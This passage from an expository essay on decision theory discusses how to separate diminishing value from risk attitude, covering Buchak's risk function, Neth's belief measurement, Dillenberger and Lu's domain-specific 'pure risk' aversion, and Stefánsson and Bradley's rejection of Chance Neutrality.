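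If the assumption holds, the same g applies to every good, so a person's choices about one kind of risk can help predict their choices about another. Alaoui and Penta imagine a Formula 1 driver who is so rich that each extra dollar is worth the same to him. He buys insurance and diversifies his investments, so his g must be concave. Yet he takes great risks on the track, so each further success in racing must be worth more to him than the last. A researcher who measured only his caution about money would wrongly predict that he races cautiously too.

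### Risk attitude as a weighting of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the attitude to risk entirely from u. In her theory, a person has beliefs about how likely outcomes are, a utility function u for how good they are, and a risk function r for how much weight to give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Her formula is the same as rank-dependent utility, except that r replaces w and the person's own beliefs replace stated odds.

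If Buchak is right, Hugo can't make all the same choices as Clara. Since he values pounds equally, his u is linear and his caution has to come from r, as in Yaari's dual theory. He can still agree with Clara about the toss between 100 and nothing, but not about tosses with a substantial lower payoff, so their choices between money lotteries are enough to distinguish them.

*Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (1994) gives a reason for this division, which is to have a single utility function that has meaning independently of risk. But the rank-dependent formula doesn't guarantee that u has such a meaning. Someone could weight outcomes by rank and also dislike risk in value. The trade-off method would then cancel the weights but still recover h(v) rather than v.

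Buchak's theory also complicates the measurement of beliefs. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how likely people think an event is by the odds at which they would bet on it. In *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, Neth (2019) imagines Alice and Bob, who both value money linearly and both know that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay only up to 10 cents. Ramsey's method would imply that Bob thinks heads has a probability of 0.1.

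Neth's solution is to find a lottery that Bob considers fair. Suppose it has ten tickets, and Bob doesn't care which of them wins him a prize. Since r is strictly increasing, equal weights imply equal probabilities, so he must give each ticket a probability of 1/10. The observer then asks what Bob would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if any of the first five tickets wins. Bob would pay 10 cents, so r(0.5) is 0.1. Bets on other numbers of tickets, in ever larger lotteries, give the value of r at every fraction between 0 and 1, and continuity determines its remaining values. Once the observer knows r, they can infer Bob's beliefs from his bets. If Bob will also pay 10 cents for a dollar bet on rain, he thinks the chance of rain is one half.

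Neth assumes that Buchak's theory describes the person and that the observer already knows u. His method can therefore separate r from belief, but it can't show whether a concave u reflects diminishing value or a dislike of risk.

### Different risks for different things

Expected utility and rank-dependent utility both imply that if someone finds two prizes equally good, swapping one for the other in a lottery makes no difference to them. Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, give an example of a traveller who violates this. She finds a holiday in Rome as good as 3,000 dollars, one in New York as good as 2,950 and one in Barcelona as good as 2,800, and she is risk-neutral about money. If swapping made no difference, a coin toss between Rome and Barcelona would be worth 2,900 dollars to her, and she would prefer New York. But she prefers the toss, because she minds risk less when the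 prizes are holidays than when they are money.

Dillenberger and Lu say that someone is more "pure risk averse" about money than about cities if they never prefer a lottery over sums of money to the same lottery over equally good cities. Matching the prizes holds their value fixed without asking anyone to compare improvements. In the full model, a person sorts prizes into domains and maximizes expected utility within each, with a function φ for each domain that represents their attitude to risk there. The value of a lottery across domains is the average of its value in each domain, weighted by probability. If we set the traveller's value of 2,800 dollars at 0 and of 3,000 at 1, and φ is linear for money and t⁴ for cities, the toss between Rome and Barcelona is worth about 0.84, or 2,968 dollars.

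The observer can infer the domains from choices. Except in a few special cases, two prizes belong to the same domain exactly when lotteries over them and any third prize obey a version of the independence axiom. A researcher could use this test to check whether a measure of risk aversion from insurance choices should carry over to investments. Alaoui and Penta's driver has a single attitude to pure risk, and differences in value explain the rest of his behaviour. Dillenberger and Lu let the attitude itself vary, which requires giving up expected utility across domains.

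Their method can't help with Clara and Hugo, whose choices all fit expected utility. Those choices form a single domain, in which only the combination of φ and value is identified. Even with several domains, the common scale of value comes from lotteries that mix domains, and the model assumes people evaluate these lotteries without any aversion to risk. So the method compares attitudes across domains, and a dislike of risk that affects every lottery equally would look like diminishing value.

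### Putting risk into the outcomes

The traveller might also enjoy a surprise. In that case, Rome after a coin toss is a better holiday for her than Rome booked in advance, and expected utility theory can explain her choice once the outcomes include the surprise.

Defenders of expected utility can explain Allais's choices in the same way. Someone who turns down a sure million and ends up with nothing may feel worse than someone who never had the offer. Suppose winning nothing normally has a utility of 0, winning 1 million a utility of 1, and winning 5 million a utility of 1.2. Both of the usual choices then fit expected utility if winning nothing after turning down a sure million has a utility below −1. That seems a reasonable description of many people's feelings.

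Almost any choice fits expected utility if the observer may redescribe outcomes freely. If an outcome's description can include the lottery it came from, the observer can give each lottery whatever expected utility they like, so any consistent ranking fits, including one that puts a dominated lottery on top. If the description can also include the rejected options, as regret requires, even the choices of someone who picks p over q, q over r and r over p fit. The observer then cannot infer the curvature of u from the choices. John Broome has proposed distinguishing outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other, but an observer who follows this rule needs a theory of rational preference before looking at the data.

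The philosophers Stefánsson and Bradley offer a more disciplined way to let risk matter. They reject Chance Neutrality, the principle that once people know whether something has happened, they should not care how likely it was. They prove that if people's beliefs also match the chances they know, this principle implies that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. They accept that beliefs should match known chances but deny that rational people must value lotteries this way.

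In their alternative theory, people can value chances themselves as well as money or holidays. An attitude to risk is then a kind of desire, and the theory needs no separate risk function like Buchak's. It again allows for someone like Hugo, who can choose exactly as Clara does. He values sure sums in proportion to their size, but he values an even chance of 100 pounds only a quarter as much as a sure 100.

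To distinguish him from Clara, an observer would have to measure the value of sure sums without using lotteries. Stefánsson and Bradley build on a theory by Richard Jeffrey in which the value of a piece of news to someone is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by that person's beliefs. This gives a scale for value without assuming anything about attitudes to known chances. But how much someone would welcome a piece of news is harder to observe than which lottery they pick. And unless the observer restricts how the value of a chance may vary, any consistent ranking of lotteries fits the theory.
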